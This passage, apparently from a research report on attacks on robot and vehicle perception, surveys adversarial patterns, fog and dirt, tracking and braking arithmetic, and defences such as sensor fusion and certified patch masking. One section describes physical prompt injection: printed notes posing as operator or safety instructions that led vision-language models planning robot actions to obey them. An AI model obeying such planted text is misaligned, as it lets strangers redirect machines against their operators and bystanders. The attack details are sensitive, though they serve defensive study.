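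The patterns on clothing and vehicles in earlier sections mostly hide a target, whereas the pattern on this bottle makes the robot treat the bottle as its target. The robot's reaction strengthens the attack, because an arm that turns towards the bottle gets a larger and clearer view of the pattern. Lee and colleagues report that the attack works under varied conditions, in the real world, and on models they had not designed it on. However, the main design is white-box, and the controller is a small single-task network, much simpler than a VLA. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists Tex3D, a texture attack on VLAs themselves, but as an experiment in simulation.

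### Printed words as commands

If a model can read, an attacker can also use written words, with no computed pattern, to change how it identifies an object. CLIP, a widely used network, turns pictures and short texts into lists of numbers and classifies a picture by picking the text whose numbers match best. A word visible in the picture shifts the picture's numbers towards that word's. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that text laid over an image could override what the image showed. SigLIP, a related network that OpenVLA uses, has the same weakness. Such a network might classify a doll as an apple if the doll had a sticker with the word "apple" on it, a mistake no person would make.

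Words in the camera's view can also tell the model what to do. This is a physical form of prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that a language model processes. In CHAI, Burbano and colleagues (2025) used a program to optimise signs against models that control cars, drones and other robots. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) explains that the signs can take over a robot's decisions without a software hack. The attacker has to know the robot's task and be able to test signs on the model, but does not need the model's parameters. In one driving scene, a model that had stopped for pedestrians decided to proceed when it saw such a sign.

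*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain printed note can be enough to mislead a vision-language model (VLM) planning a robot's actions. The researchers photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note, then had three VLMs plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. They tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless one ("Have a nice day!") with three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the command. Each model received every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the plan matched the note's intended result, which was usually to put the fruit in the wrong basket.

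The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the error. Success rates varied widely between notes. Simple labels, such as one marking a basket as the default for fruit, had no effect. Notes written as if they came from an operator, the system or a safety rule worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

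The notes misled Gemini more often when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule instead of naming only the fruit and the basket. Their overall success rate rose from 26% to 41%. Notes that rewrote the rule had never worked with the shorter commands, but they succeeded in 38% of Gemini's trials with the explicit ones. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

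In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the text correctly and followed it as an instruction, so better image recognition would not have helped. A model should take account of a real notice that the blue basket is out of order, but it cannot check from the photograph who wrote the notice.

Qwen mentioned the notes in its explanations less often than Gemini and GPT-4o did, and it rejected a larger share of those it mentioned. The percentages reported by Samarakoon and colleagues imply that Qwen obeyed about 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. They attribute Qwen's low rate to overlooking the notes and state that it obeyed every time its explanation mentioned one, but by their own counts, its explanation mentioned the note and rejected it in a fifth of the failed attacks.

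The experiment tested only written plans. The models were given still photographs, no robot arm moved, and the worst outcome was a plan to put a banana in the wrong basket. All three models are also well behind those in RoboSpoof. Masking all text in the picture stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read shelf labels or medicine packets can't use this defense.

### Do better models cope better, and do any of them stop?

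A more capable model can make a robot more resistant to some attacks but more vulnerable to others. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, OpenVLA-OFT withstood camera attacks far better than the older OpenVLA, partly because it combines several cameras. But it also follows instructions more closely, and when the researchers injected a false voice command not to move, it completed at most 7% of its tasks, while OpenVLA completed 28% to 78%. Similarly, a model can obey a printed note only if it reads well.

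A bad decision is also more dangerous when the model is capable, because a weak model often fails to carry out the harmful instructions it accepts. In RoboHarm, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 harmful tasks it attempted, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model, attempted 71 and completed six.

None of this suggests that stronger models have learned to stop when they cannot see. The five models in RoboSpoof were among the most capable available in autumn 2026, and four of them almost always went ahead with blurred images. Gemini 4 Argon held back in 33 of its 60 blurred trials, so a current model can be this cautious. It may have noticed that the picture was poor or objected to the instruction, but the count doesn't show which. A fair test would also include harmless tasks under the same blur, because refusing every task when the camera mists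 over would keep a robot safe but make it much less useful.

Most VLAs have no comparable option. Digital Trends notes that MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, so its failures do not count as safety decisions. Without a separate check on the camera, a robot like this is designed in a way that makes its failures dangerous.

A robot may also fail to stop for a hazard that is clearly visible to its camera. *EnvTrap* (2026) describes attacks that change only the surroundings, so that a normally safe movement becomes hazardous. The benchmark has 143 templates, each with a safe scene, a trap and a control scene. The VLAs tested, and related controllers that predict how a scene will develop, tended to make their usual movement even when the change had made it dangerous. With an added module trained to consider consequences, the share of traps triggered fell by 76.3 percentage points in simulation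 and 62.9 on physical robots. In simulation, robots with the module still completed more than 77% of the safe tasks.

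## Do the attacks work on moving machines outside the laboratory?

Most of the success rates in the previous sections come from tests on single frames, still photographs or images from a camera on a stand. In these open-loop tests, the model's answer does not affect the next picture. *AD²* (2026) contrasts them with closed-loop tests, in which each decision moves the machine and so changes what its camera records next.

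An attack that succeeds on most individual frames can still fail in a closed loop, where the machine moves in response to what it detects. The distance and angle change as the machine moves, so a pattern that works at 20 m may fail at 10 m. A tracker keeps following the target through short gaps in detection, and the planner often has time to wait for later frames before acting. The attacker also rarely knows which model the machine runs.

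### From missed frames to lost tracks

A tracker usually starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes it after a run of misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list settings from three sources. The driving system Baidu Apollo starts a track after four detections and deletes it after six misses. The corresponding numbers are three and five for Autoware.AI, another driving system, and four and 40 for a tracker from a research paper.

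If the detector misses each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance that it misses the next n frames in a row is pⁿ:

| Chance of missing each frame | 6 misses in a row | 10 misses in a row | 40 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 67% |

An attack that hides a person in 80% of frames has only an 11% chance of hiding them in all of any given ten frames. At 95%, the chance is 60%, so a small improvement in a strong attack can matter a great deal.

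However, the longer an attack lasts, the more likely it is to break the track. Over 60 frames, or two seconds of video, an attack that hides a person in 80% of frames has about a 79% chance of causing ten misses in a row at some point. The tracker then has to start again. If it needs three detections in a row, the chance of getting them in any particular three frames is 0.2³ = 0.008, and the chance of getting them at some point in two seconds is still only about 32%. A disguise therefore hides a person much better if it already works when the robot comes into range than if the robot first has to lose an existing track.

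Real frames are not independent and misses cluster, so the timing of misses matters as well as their number. Suppose a detector misses a person in 80 of the 100 frames recorded as a robot approaches. The tracker may be able to follow the person through most of the misses if they are scattered, but if they are the first 80 frames, there is no track until the robot is close. Whether it stops in time then depends on its stopping distance.

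### Braking distance

Ignoring reaction time, a machine needs this much room to stop:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) needs about 20 m to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and 36 m if it brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s². To make a hard-braking car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden until the car is within 20 m. After that, it hardly matters whether the car detects the sign, because it can't stop in time.

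A patrol robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs only 1.1 m to stop. An attack meant to cause a collision would have to keep working until the robot is within about that distance of the person. Some printed patches work at that range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports its strongest results at 1 to 1.5 m. But an intruder trying to avoid detection would first have to approach from farther away, where such a patch is weaker.

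### Simulated drives towards a stop sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks on single frames can make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They printed signs with three published attack patterns, filmed them outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance. They then ran a driving simulator that removed the sign from the detector's output at those rates while a tracker, planner and controller drove the car.

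In ten runs at each speed from 25 to 35 mph, none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a stop-sign violation, even though the most successful one had a per-frame success rate of 71.2%. The tracker was always tracking the stop sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and under one attack YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames from 15 to 20 m away.

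The 71.2% figure is also misleading, because most of the attack's apparent success was due to distance. The figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest, the detector (an old model, YOLOv2) never found even a clean sign. Averaged the same way, it missed the clean sign 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

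The researchers then redesigned the patterns for the part of the approach that matters, from the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign to the braking distance. They also matched the mix of sign sizes to what a camera records during a drive. The sign appears small for much longer than it appears large, so a size of s pixels occurs in proportion to 1/s². These changes raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%. The success rate per frame rose much less, from 41% to 62% for the attack on YOLOv5.

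In simulation, cars hit a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt in 47% of runs on average with the original pattern, and in 82% with a redesigned one. The zero result for stop signs therefore doesn't apply to every kind of target.

The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, treating frames as independent. Clustered misses can break a track when scattered misses would not, so the experiment may have made some attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

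### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently misled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and found that such success is rare. They drove four recent cars from popular brands past altered signs on the roof of a car park. They computed the patterns with three published methods for hiding signs, applying each method to two public detectors. Two of the cars displayed stop signs and three displayed speed limits, which made 30 combinations of pattern and car function.

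Of these, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

Part of the explanation may be that the software remembers signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a clean sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during the whole approach. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the approach consists of m segments, each long enough for the software to register a sign, and f is the attack's success rate in each:

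chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and five segments, the chance of hiding a real sign is 3% and the chance of creating a false one is 97%. The researchers applied the general version of these formulas, which allows a different rate for each distance, to measurements of one hiding attack on the detector it was designed for. The attack's success rate was 57% per frame but 7% for the whole approach.

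Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop sign had this memory, and the car without it displayed the sign despite all six patterns. Another likely reason is that the patterns were computed on models unlike those in the cars. Most of the literature avoids this problem by studying attackers who know the target model's inner workings. Li and colleagues' *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 29 attacks on visual perception, 20 of which are designed for such an attacker.

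The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, they drove at only 5 mph, which gave the software about 22 seconds to find a sign from 50 m away. At 30 mph it would have had less than four. Three runs are too few to rule out an unreliable attack, since one that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

The 6.7% is the chance that a randomly chosen pattern works on a randomly chosen car function. An attacker who can rent the same car and try all six patterns beforehand has better odds. The test covered five car functions, two for stop signs and three for speed limits. For one of the five, this attacker would have found a pattern that worked every time.

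### Errors that feed on themselves

In a closed loop, a small error can also grow. If a car steers slightly too far to the left, the next picture shows the road from an unusual position, which can make the next steering decision worse.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested how sensor disturbances affect a full-size Volkswagen on a public street. They took 72 kinds of disturbance from earlier research, such as blur, fog and missing lidar points, and applied them first to recorded data. They then applied the ones their computer could process fast enough to the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. One neural network steered using only the camera, and a separate system used lidar to find obstacles and plan a path.

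Tests on recorded images poorly predicted how the car drove. For the camera, larger steering errors on the recordings were associated with more failed drives (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), but none of the five worst disturbances on the recordings were among the five worst on the road. One image filter barely changed the steering on recorded images, but with it at full strength, the car collided after 96% of the route. Artificial raindrops had a much larger effect on the recordings, but the car completed its route with them at full strength.

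The same steering network did worse with real raindrops than with artificial ones. It failed in all nine drives with raindrops, mud on the windscreen or low sun, and completed one of three on a wet road. The route was longer than in the test with artificial drops, which may account for some of the difference. Still, simulated dirt and weather can evidently understate the effect of real dirt and weather, and most of the numbers on soiling in this field come from simulation. A second version of the network, trained on disturbed images as well as undisturbed ones, completed all 12 drives in these conditions.

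This network only steers, and it had learned to drive on this one street, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how a commercial car would perform. The lidar results are more relevant to target recognition. In the drives that succeeded, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m on average, but detections sometimes vanished for a few frames and then returned. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that such short gaps can be enough to cause a collision, because the planner keeps changing its path. The gaps may therefore be dangerous even if a tracker can bridge them.

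### Drones that follow a person

An attacker can also exploit the closed loop. Many drones that follow a person keep their distance by keeping the box round that person the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed a computed pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracker draw too small a box. If the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone flies in to half its original distance. As it approaches, the camera records the pattern in more detail and the box can shrink further. The patterned bottle described earlier drew a robot arm towards it in much the same way.

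The researchers computed patterns for each of four trackers and tested them from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m. For safety, a person on the ground carried the drone forward until the tracker's box regained its original size. The drone came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some trials had started closer than that. The collision results are more telling. A pattern designed to keep working as the drone approached brought it within half a metre in every trial on the two trackers tested with it, while simpler patterns never did so on any of the four.

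These tests used the same person and place as the videos used to compute the patterns. Patterns also transferred poorly between trackers. The improved design scored 54% on the tracker it was made for but only 4% on others, using a measure that averages success over many thresholds. A simpler design scored 13% on the others, perhaps because it looked somewhat like a standing person. Even so, Xie and colleagues demonstrated the attack on three commercial drones without knowing their software, and the demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed.

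In the physical tests of *Banshee*, the sound-based attack, Li and colleagues made the tracker switch to the wrong person in 79.1% of trials on average. The 95.5% mentioned earlier also includes trials in which the tracker lost its target without switching to another. The in-flight tests took place at a height of about 5 m and used the drone's own closed-source tracker.

Physical closed-loop tests are still uncommon, and some use very small machines. *Beyond Crash* (2026), for example, uses a small model car to physically test an attack in which one vehicle gradually draws another off its route.

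### Glare, fog and dust without an attacker

Evidence from ordinary traffic comes from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes by camera alone while a human driver supervises. Tesla added software that is supposed to recognise when poor visibility keeps the cameras from seeing the road and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software fails.

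NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. An upgrade means the agency has found signs of a real and significant problem, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla more questions, with answers due by 12 August.

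NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD covers nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

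NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), adds that the drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards, or that they had to intervene. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. Jalopnik quotes Elon Musk as saying at the time that radar had begun to add more noise than useful information.

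NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD drives through glare or fog without failing. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. But the crashes suggest that, even without an attacker, a commercial system can fail to detect in time that its cameras can't see the road. Fog and glare can also affect every frame for many seconds, which causes the long runs of missed detections that a tracker can't bridge.

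### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Attacks that use computed patterns usually do work on moving machines outside the laboratory. However, a print made on a public model will probably fail on a machine whose software the attacker has never tested, and an attack can have a high success rate per frame without changing the drive. The test of commercial cars is the best evidence for this, and the stop-sign simulation shows one way it happens.

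Neither study included a determined attacker. The commercial test used patterns from earlier papers without adapting them to the cars. When the other study adapted its patterns to the whole driving system, violations rose from no runs to most runs. Someone who can buy the same model of drone or car, test on it in private and choose when to act has advantages that no published test on commercial cars has measured. Such an attacker is less likely than a vandal with a bag, but the average failure rate of untested prints is a poor guide to what they could do.

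Laboratory tests may well understate the danger of crude interference such as mud, glare and fog. These don't depend on the details of a model, so transfer between models isn't a problem. In the Volkswagen tests, real raindrops did more harm than simulated ones, and the Tesla crashes happened on ordinary roads.

None of these tests involved a security robot, but the same reasoning about memory applies to one that raises an alarm as soon as it has a confirmed track. An intruder in a patterned coat has to stay undetected throughout the robot's approach, because a single track is enough to alert a guard. Wasting the guard's time with a false alarm is much easier, because it takes only one false track.

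## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A detector gives the same output for a blocked lens as for an empty street, so the most basic defence is to check whether the camera is producing a usable image.

### Noticing and cleaning a dirty lens

A soiling detector is a neural network that learns from example images to mark the parts of an image affected by dirt or water. CVPR Daily, a newsletter of the computer-vision conference CVPR, describes WoodScape, a public dataset with more than 10,000 images of mud and water droplets on fisheye cameras. Carmakers mount these cameras on the outside of the car, where they get dirty easily. A WoodScape researcher told the newsletter that most algorithms that learn without hand-made labels don't help with detecting soiling.

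In *DRIVE Labs*, Bajpayee describes ClearSightNet, a neural network that Nvidia built for cars. It distinguishes areas of the image that mud, snow or direct sun has made unusable from areas where rain, glare or fog only reduces visibility, and calculates what share of the image is affected. The car can then block self-driving from starting, prompt the driver to clean the lens, or give less weight to what the camera detects. ClearSightNet takes 0.7 to 1.3 ms per frame on Nvidia's Xavier car computer, which is at most 4% of the time between frames at 30 frames a second. Bajpayee gives no error rates.

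A simpler tamper alarm compares each picture with recent ones and goes off when the view suddenly turns dark, blank or blurred. It catches a bag over the camera but not dust that builds up over weeks, and it may give a false alarm when someone switches off the lights.

A wiper, water jet or blast of air can remove rain and fresh mud once the robot detects them on the lens. None of these removes spray paint or scratches, and a dry wiper can smear a small splash over the whole view. Checking and cleaning the lens do not help against a patterned coat.

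### What false alarms cost

In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) trained a network to recognise vandalised cameras. They took 5,000 street images and covered 10% to 30% of each with artificial obstructions. The network told clean from obstructed images with 97% accuracy. A robot checks its camera thirty times a second, so if the network is wrong about 3% of clean frames, it raises a false alarm about once a second.

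Most alarms would also be false, because lenses are usually clean. If something blocked the lens in one frame out of 1,000, then in 100,000 frames the network would detect 97 of the 100 blocked ones and raise 2,997 false alarms on the other 99,900. That is about 31 false alarms for every real one. With so many false alarms, a guard sent to check the robot each time would soon stop responding.

The usual remedy is to respond only after the alarm has lasted for some time. Requiring 30 alarms in a row removes nearly all isolated errors, but it delays the response by a second. A patrol robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time, more than the 1.1 m it needs to stop. Waiting also doesn't remove persistent errors, because a dark doorway that looks like a covered lens in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

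### Repairing the picture

Software can also try to fill in the hidden part of the image. Choudhry and Das's system first identifies which of five patterns the obstruction follows, such as scattered specks or a band across the top, and marks the affected pixels. It then chooses a repair method to suit the pattern. They compared several methods on 500 image pairs, counting how many of the objects a YOLOv8 detector found in the clean image it also found in the repaired one:

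| Repair | Objects found | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | – |
| Median filter (replaces specks with typical nearby values) | 21.4% | 0.3 ms |
| Telea (extends the surroundings inwards) | 60.7% | 8 ms |
| LaMa (a network trained to fill gaps) | 66.7% | 170 ms |
| Stable Diffusion (an image generator) | 33.9% | 8.6 s |
| Copying from a clean picture of the same view | 96.7% | 0.8 ms |

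Two of the methods made detection much worse than leaving the dirt in place. The image generator also led to 566 false detections on the 400 pairs without scattered specks, compared with 193 in all 500 unrepaired images. A generator fills gaps with plausible content, so it may add a car that isn't there or omit a real pedestrian.

Copying from a clean picture works only if the robot has one taken from exactly the same position. When the researchers shifted the clean picture by 2 pixels, the detector found 80.2% of the objects, and at 20 pixels it found 59.5%, hardly more than with no repair. A moving robot can't rely on its earlier frames as clean pictures, although a second camera with an overlapping view might help.

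Choudhry and Das therefore added a quality gate, which rejects a repaired image if it leads to fewer correct detections or more false ones than the unrepaired image. The gate raised the share of objects the complete system found from 30.4% to 60.8%, two percentage points higher than with no repair. But the gate needs the clean image to determine which detections are correct, and a robot with a dirty lens doesn't have one. The researchers suggest substitutes, such as agreement with other sensors, but haven't tested them.

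Repair looks more promising for raindrops. In a test on clean images overlaid with the outlines of 75 real windscreen artefacts, the inpainting model LaMa raised the detector's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.84. But if an opaque blot completely hides a person, filling it with pavement makes the scene look safer than it is.

### Adding other sensors

Sensor fusion gives a robot information that doesn't depend on the camera. For example, a printed pattern or a dark street affects lidar much less than it affects a camera.

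Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested how well a fused detector copes when one of its sensors degrades. BEVFusion converts camera images and lidar points into maps seen from above, merges the maps and looks for objects in the result. The researchers blurred parts of the camera images using dirt patterns from WoodScape, and imitated very heavy weather by deleting 90% of the lidar points at random. They did not retrain the model. The table gives its mAP on the nuScenes driving recordings:

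| Sensors in use | Undisturbed | Camera soiled | 90% of lidar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6% | 20.9% | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7% | – | 34.1% |
| Both | 68.5% | 65.7% | 50.1% |

When the detector also used lidar, soiling the camera lowered its score by less than 3 points instead of nearly 15. A clean camera protected less well against failing lidar, but it still raised the score from 34.1% to 50.1%. The two disturbances are not equally severe, so the table doesn't show which sensor is more fragile. Deleting random points also thins the lidar data evenly, whereas mud on the lidar's cover would remove all the data from some directions.

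The results were much worse when lidar failed completely. Yu, Tao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, a paper from 2023, removed all lidar points from three other fused detectors and, in a separate test, all cameras except the front one:

| Detector | All sensors | Lidar and front camera | All cameras, no lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9% | 64.4% | 0% |
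| MVX-Net | 61.0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9% | 31.6% | 0% |

All three fused models detected nothing without lidar, although every camera was working. A camera-only detector scored 34.9% on the same data. The fused models depend on lidar because they use its measurements to select which parts of the camera images to search.

A working lidar can still miss objects. Yu and colleagues show a black car in the rain that reflected almost no laser light. When they deleted all the lidar points on a random half of the objects, TransFusion's score fell from 66.9% to 34.6%, even though the objects were still visible in the images. Retraining on such failures helped moderately.

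Late fusion, an older design, avoids this dependence by running a separate detector for each sensor and merging their lists of objects. If one sensor fails, the other sensor's detector still works. Yu and colleagues point out that this design means more software to maintain and that its parts are hard to train together. The designer also has to decide what to do when the lists differ. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of people and raise false alarms 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. Accepting a person whom either one reports cuts misses to 0.01% but raises false alarms to nearly 2%. Accepting only people whom both report swaps these two rates.

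### When both sensors fail together

The 0.01% assumes that nothing affects both sensors at once. In practice, thick fog weakens both lidar and cameras, and a blanket over the robot covers everything. Suppose each sensor still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. Then the shared failures occur 0.1% of the time and each sensor fails separately 0.9% of the time:

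chance that both fail = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

This is about eleven times the figure for independent sensors. A third sensor with the same shared failures would barely help, because the 0.1% from those failures would remain. Mounting the sensors in different places, with separate covers and power supplies, would help more.

An attacker can also deliberately look for one way to make several sensors fail. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed an object whose shape misled a camera and a lidar at the same time. The clothing described earlier evaded detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Such attacks take more work than printing a pattern to fool one camera. Fusion therefore protects well against accidents and casual vandals, but less well against someone who has studied the machine.

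### Training on attacks

Instead of adding sensors, a manufacturer can make the model itself harder to mislead. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to choose the model's parameters to minimise

average over training images of (the largest error that any allowed change to the image can cause)

For each batch of images, a program searches for the most harmful change within set limits, such as the best pattern for a patch of a given size. The training step then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered images. If the search takes ten steps, each needing about as much computation as a normal training step, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished robot runs no slower.

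The main weakness of adversarial training is that it assumes limits on what an attacker can change. A model trained against small patches may still fail against a patterned coat. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) notes that existing defences often generalise poorly to new kinds of attack. A single set of the adversarial shirts and trousers mentioned earlier also defeated several defence methods.

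Training on ordinary disturbances such as blur and rain takes less computation because it skips the search for the worst case, and it made the Volkswagen's steering network far more reliable in real dirt and weather. But the disturbances have to leave useful information intact, or the robot may lose an ability, as the arm did when it learned to ignore colour.

### Agreement across frames

A robot can also compare several frames before it identifies an object. Joshi and colleagues combined this with four other defences for reading traffic signs and lights. Their system uses two forward-facing cameras, one medium-range and one long-range. It simplifies the images to remove fine patterns, uses a model trained to give less extreme scores, measures how uncertain each camera's answer is, and checks the cameras against each other. Finally, it takes a vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight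 to sharp, unobstructed ones.

Together, these measures cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. Voting was the most effective single step, but it accounts for only the last part of the drop, from 23.6% to 18.2%. The success rate is the share of disturbed images that the model misread, including any it would have misread anyway. The disturbances included natural effects such as rain and glare as well as computed attacks.

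When the researchers designed attacks against the defence itself, the attack success rate rose to 26.4%. This figure is more relevant for a determined attacker, though it is still lower than the rate against the undefended detector. They tested only 15 disturbances physically, which they consider too few for statistics.

Voting across frames helps only if the recognition system is usually right in each frame. If seven frames get one vote each and their errors are independent, an attack that succeeds in 20% of frames wins the vote only 3% of the time. An attack that succeeds in 60% of frames wins 71% of the time, so voting makes a strong attack more reliable. Mud on the lens or a pattern that works from every angle can mislead the camera in frame after frame, which makes the majority vote wrong.

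Voting also adds a delay, which Joshi and colleagues put at 167 to 233 ms. This is a problem when a traffic light changes suddenly. A car at 35 mph travels up to 3.6 m in that time, but a patrol robot at 1.5 m/s covers only 35 cm.

### Certified defence against patches

Most defences may fail against a later, cleverer attack. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can change the model's answer on certain images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a well-known certified defence for image classifiers. It assumes that the attacker controls one square patch, up to a given size, anywhere in the image. The attacker may print anything on the patch and may know everything about the model and the defence.

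PatchCleanser tries to cover the patch without knowing where it is, in a procedure called double masking:

1. Prepare a set of square masks such that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is.
2. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each minority answer in turn. Keep the mask that produced it and add every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. If the answer never changes, return it.
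4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Most masks miss the sticker, so the majority answer is "speed limit". One mask hides the sticker, and the classifier answers "stop". Adding a second mask doesn't change this answer, because the sticker is already hidden, so PatchCleanser returns "stop". Another mask might hide only half the sticker, leading the classifier to answer "yield". Adding a second mask that hides the whole sticker changes that answer to "stop", so PatchCleanser discards "yield".

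If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the defence is guaranteed to return the correct answer, whatever is on the patch. One of the masks, M, covers the patch. Any wrong minority answer fails the test when M is the second mask, because the patch is hidden and the classifier is right. A wrong minority answer therefore can't replace a correct majority. If the majority is wrong, the correct answer from M is a minority answer, and it passes the test because M keeps the patch hidden whichever second mask is added.

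PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. It guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% of images against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic sign images when it used normally trained classifiers. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and without them signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. When the researchers trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, the certified share rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

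This protection reduces accuracy on clean signs. The larger of the two classifiers classified 99.2% of them correctly with normal training and no defence, but 93.7% with the special training and the defence. In a test with computed patches, accuracy improved from 76.6% to 85.7%. If all errors are equally harmful, these figures imply that the defence reduces total errors only when more than about 38% of signs carry such a patch. A stronger attack on the undefended classifier would lower that break-even point, but a city with few adversarial stickers would still be better off without this version of the defence.

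The defence is also slow. With the 36 masks Saxena and colleagues used, a clean image needs 36 runs of the classifier instead of one, and a disputed image can need up to 666. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds with a single round in which several different masks cover each possible patch position, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to its square. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

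### What the certificate doesn't cover

PatchCleanser's proof assumes that everything outside one small square is undisturbed and that the classifier can recognise the object when masks cover part of it. Mud on the lens that covers half the image breaks these assumptions, because no mask in the set hides all the mud, and a mask large enough to do so would hide the object too. A greasy film, stripes from a flickering lamp and a coat patterned all over also extend beyond the square.

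Even for small patches, the percentage describes a set of test images, not the picture in front of the robot. Researchers compute the certificate from a clean image whose correct label they know. *MRCert* (2026), which proposes a way to certify images after deployment, reports that PatchCleanser certifies none of the images that already carry a successful adversarial patch. Such a patch makes the model's answers for masked copies of the image disagree, and the certificate requires them all to agree. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but the robot can't confirm it.

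PatchCleanser also gives one label to a whole image, whereas a detector has to find an unknown number of objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give an image several labels, such as "person" and "car", but the labels don't show where the person is. Running the classifier on each box that a detector draws would still miss anyone the patch hides from the detector, because there would be no box to check.

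### GARD and SABER

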